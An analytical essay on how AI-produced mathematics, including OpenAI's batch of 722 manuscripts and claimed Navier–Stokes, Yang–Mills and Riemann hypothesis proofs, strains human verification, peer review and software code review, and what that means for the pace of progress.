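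OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and said some results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that OpenAI published about half the results without fully verifying them.

OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts a day after releasing them in a batch of 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one wrong sign invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de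 IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says experts found the error that led to the withdrawals.

Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that isn't an error rate, because nobody could have read all 722 in a day. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the proofs Lean hasn't checked. There seems to be no public count of how many of those proofs have since been confirmed by outsiders.

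One reason is that the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it. Referees can't confirm that a proof is correct if they can't follow it, even when it is.

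The papers also take far less time to produce than to check. OpenAI says an average result took ChatGPT Pro about three hours of thinking, or about 1,100 hours for 372 results, not counting time spent on problems it failed to solve. If an expert needed two weeks to check each result, checking them all would take one person 14 years. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which OpenAI consulted, seems to have recognised this problem. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the group advised AI companies to publish Lean proofs, explain how they chose their problems, and pay for experts to analyse the results.

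Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model couldn't solve. Besides making the work more open, this would help mathematicians judge how far to trust the model's next proof. They could put some trust in it if the model reported that it had failed on the other 3,600 or so problems, but they should trust it much less if it produced thousands of confident but wrong proofs that OpenAI then filtered out.

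Lean can check whether a theorem is true, but it can't check whether the theorem is new. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results in August 2026, each with a formal proof. Scientific American reported that experts found two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* describes a worse mistake of this kind from October 2025. OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but it had only found solutions that other people had already published.

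### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI announced on 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), that they do. The proof has an outside force pushing the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for about 88 hours, and that verifying it in Lean took another 17.

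Mathematicians take much longer to accept a result. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, said three days later that the problem had "apparently been settled". But Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that Clay will consider a solution only after it has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. The machine work took 105 hours, or 0.6% of those two years. OpenAI says it won't claim the prize, and mathematicians don't have to wait two years to use the theorem.

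Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof with its Lean code and found that they don't match. The written proof limits the size of a solution using four extra derivatives, or successive rates of change, of the input. The closest result in the code is weaker because it needs five. Elsewhere, the code proves a different limit on the effect of pressure, using a different argument.

They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is very probably true, but the written proof still needs ordinary review. Readers who only want to use the theorem can rely on the code, but they can't assume that Lean has checked any particular step of the written proof.

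The formal proof doesn't settle who deserves credit either. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's system had drawn on their drafts. OpenAI denied that its staff or agents had seen the work before it was public, but said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

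### Proofs that nobody yet understands

On 20 November Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out. He had worked on it with Claude, and the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the organisation that develops Lean and another that supports its shared library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming the statement. The newspaper's other article quotes the certificate and gives its date, so it is more likely to be right. Also on 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force. Nobody could fully check that paper because they hadn't released a file of numerical data on which a key step depends,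 and the delay lasted longer than the specialists took to certify 17 million lines.

OpenAI's October claim about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces of nature, shows how little of a proof people may now read. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted a proof that the theory is mathematically sound about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. They checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem. The written proof is 1,147 pages long, and they said they didn't claim to fully understand it. (The proof covers only the first half of the official problem.)

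Alpöge admits that he doesn't yet fully understand his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release it in that state. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct, but said mathematicians had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and a correct proof immediately establishes all of them. People won't get new methods to use elsewhere until somebody works out the ideas in the proof, though an AI system that builds on formal proofs might not need to wait for that.

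### The load on reviewers

Peer review depends on people with limited time. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, up 38% from 15,671 in 2024. Submissions to ICLR, another large conference, rose from about 11,600 for the 2025 meeting to about 19,500 for 2026. This growth can't all be due to AI, because the field was already growing quickly.

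Reviewers use AI too. Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, estimated that AI entirely wrote about 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews. The company benefits from a high estimate, and detectors make mistakes, but even half that share would be thousands of reviews.

arXiv, the website where many researchers post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting surveys of the literature and opinion papers unless they had already passed peer review, because moderators were getting hundreds of surveys a month. In January 2026 it stopped treating a university email address as enough to let a first-time author post. Both rules cut the number of papers coming in, but neither adds anyone to check the rest.

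AI reviewers could add checking capacity if they make different mistakes from the AI authors. Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If they miss them independently, only 1% get past both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. Disagreements are also hard to interpret. When Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the October manuscripts, it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". The proof could be wrong, or the weaker model could have failed to follow it, and someone still has to find out which.

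### More code, but not as many more releases

Software gives some idea of what happens when production speeds up. The 802 developers studied by He and colleagues (2026) submitted changes at 2.09 times the baseline rate. Reviewers therefore had much more to check, but we can't tell from a count of submissions whether they kept up.

Suppose a team's developers used to submit 80 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 100. If submissions rise to 2.09 times their earlier level, or 167 a week, the reviewers can still finish only 100. The team's output rises by only 25%, and the backlog grows by 67 changes a week. To find out whether this is happening, researchers would need to measure how long changes wait for review and how many of them the reviewers reject.

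Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) estimated that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%. At those rates, each release has about 2.2 times as much coding activity behind it as before. A shortage of reviewers would produce this pattern, but developers might also be putting more changes into each release, writing a lot of code that isn't worth releasing, or spending most of their time deciding what customers need. The study is good evidence that something other than writing code limits releases, but it doesn't show that checking is the limit. A better experiment would be to give randomly chosen teams extra reviewers or better automatic tests and measure whether they release more.

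### Where checking will slow progress

Slow checking is least likely to delay results that have a short, agreed statement and a test that software can run. Formal mathematics is the clearest example. Lean hosts a public contest in which people review each new problem once and software then checks every solution, much as Donoho would want. Some human work remains even in formal mathematics. OpenAI formalised its claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain problems are for computers, but still asked outside experts to verify and explain it.

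Results that must be tested in the outside world support the gradual reading. Medicine and materials science have nothing like the proof checker Lean. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, however quickly AI designed the drug. AI might find an early sign that predicts survival, but researchers would first have to follow patients long enough to know that the sign is reliable.

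In AI research, small training experiments produce results within minutes, but finding out whether a new model is better at a wide range of real work can take many months.

Peer review hardly slows this research, because a company can use a new method without publishing it. Only the company's own checks can delay its use, and a company under pressure from rivals could shorten them. Slow checking therefore keeps the transition gradual only if companies wait for the checks to finish.

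Skipping checks is risky, though, because later work builds on earlier work. If each of 20 successive changes has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is only 36%. The wrong sign in OpenAI's manuscript invalidated two other manuscripts as well, and the error was easy to trace because the manuscripts were public and their arguments explicit. A bad change to a training method may make the next model only slightly worse, so a company that had skipped its checks could spend months finding the change responsible.
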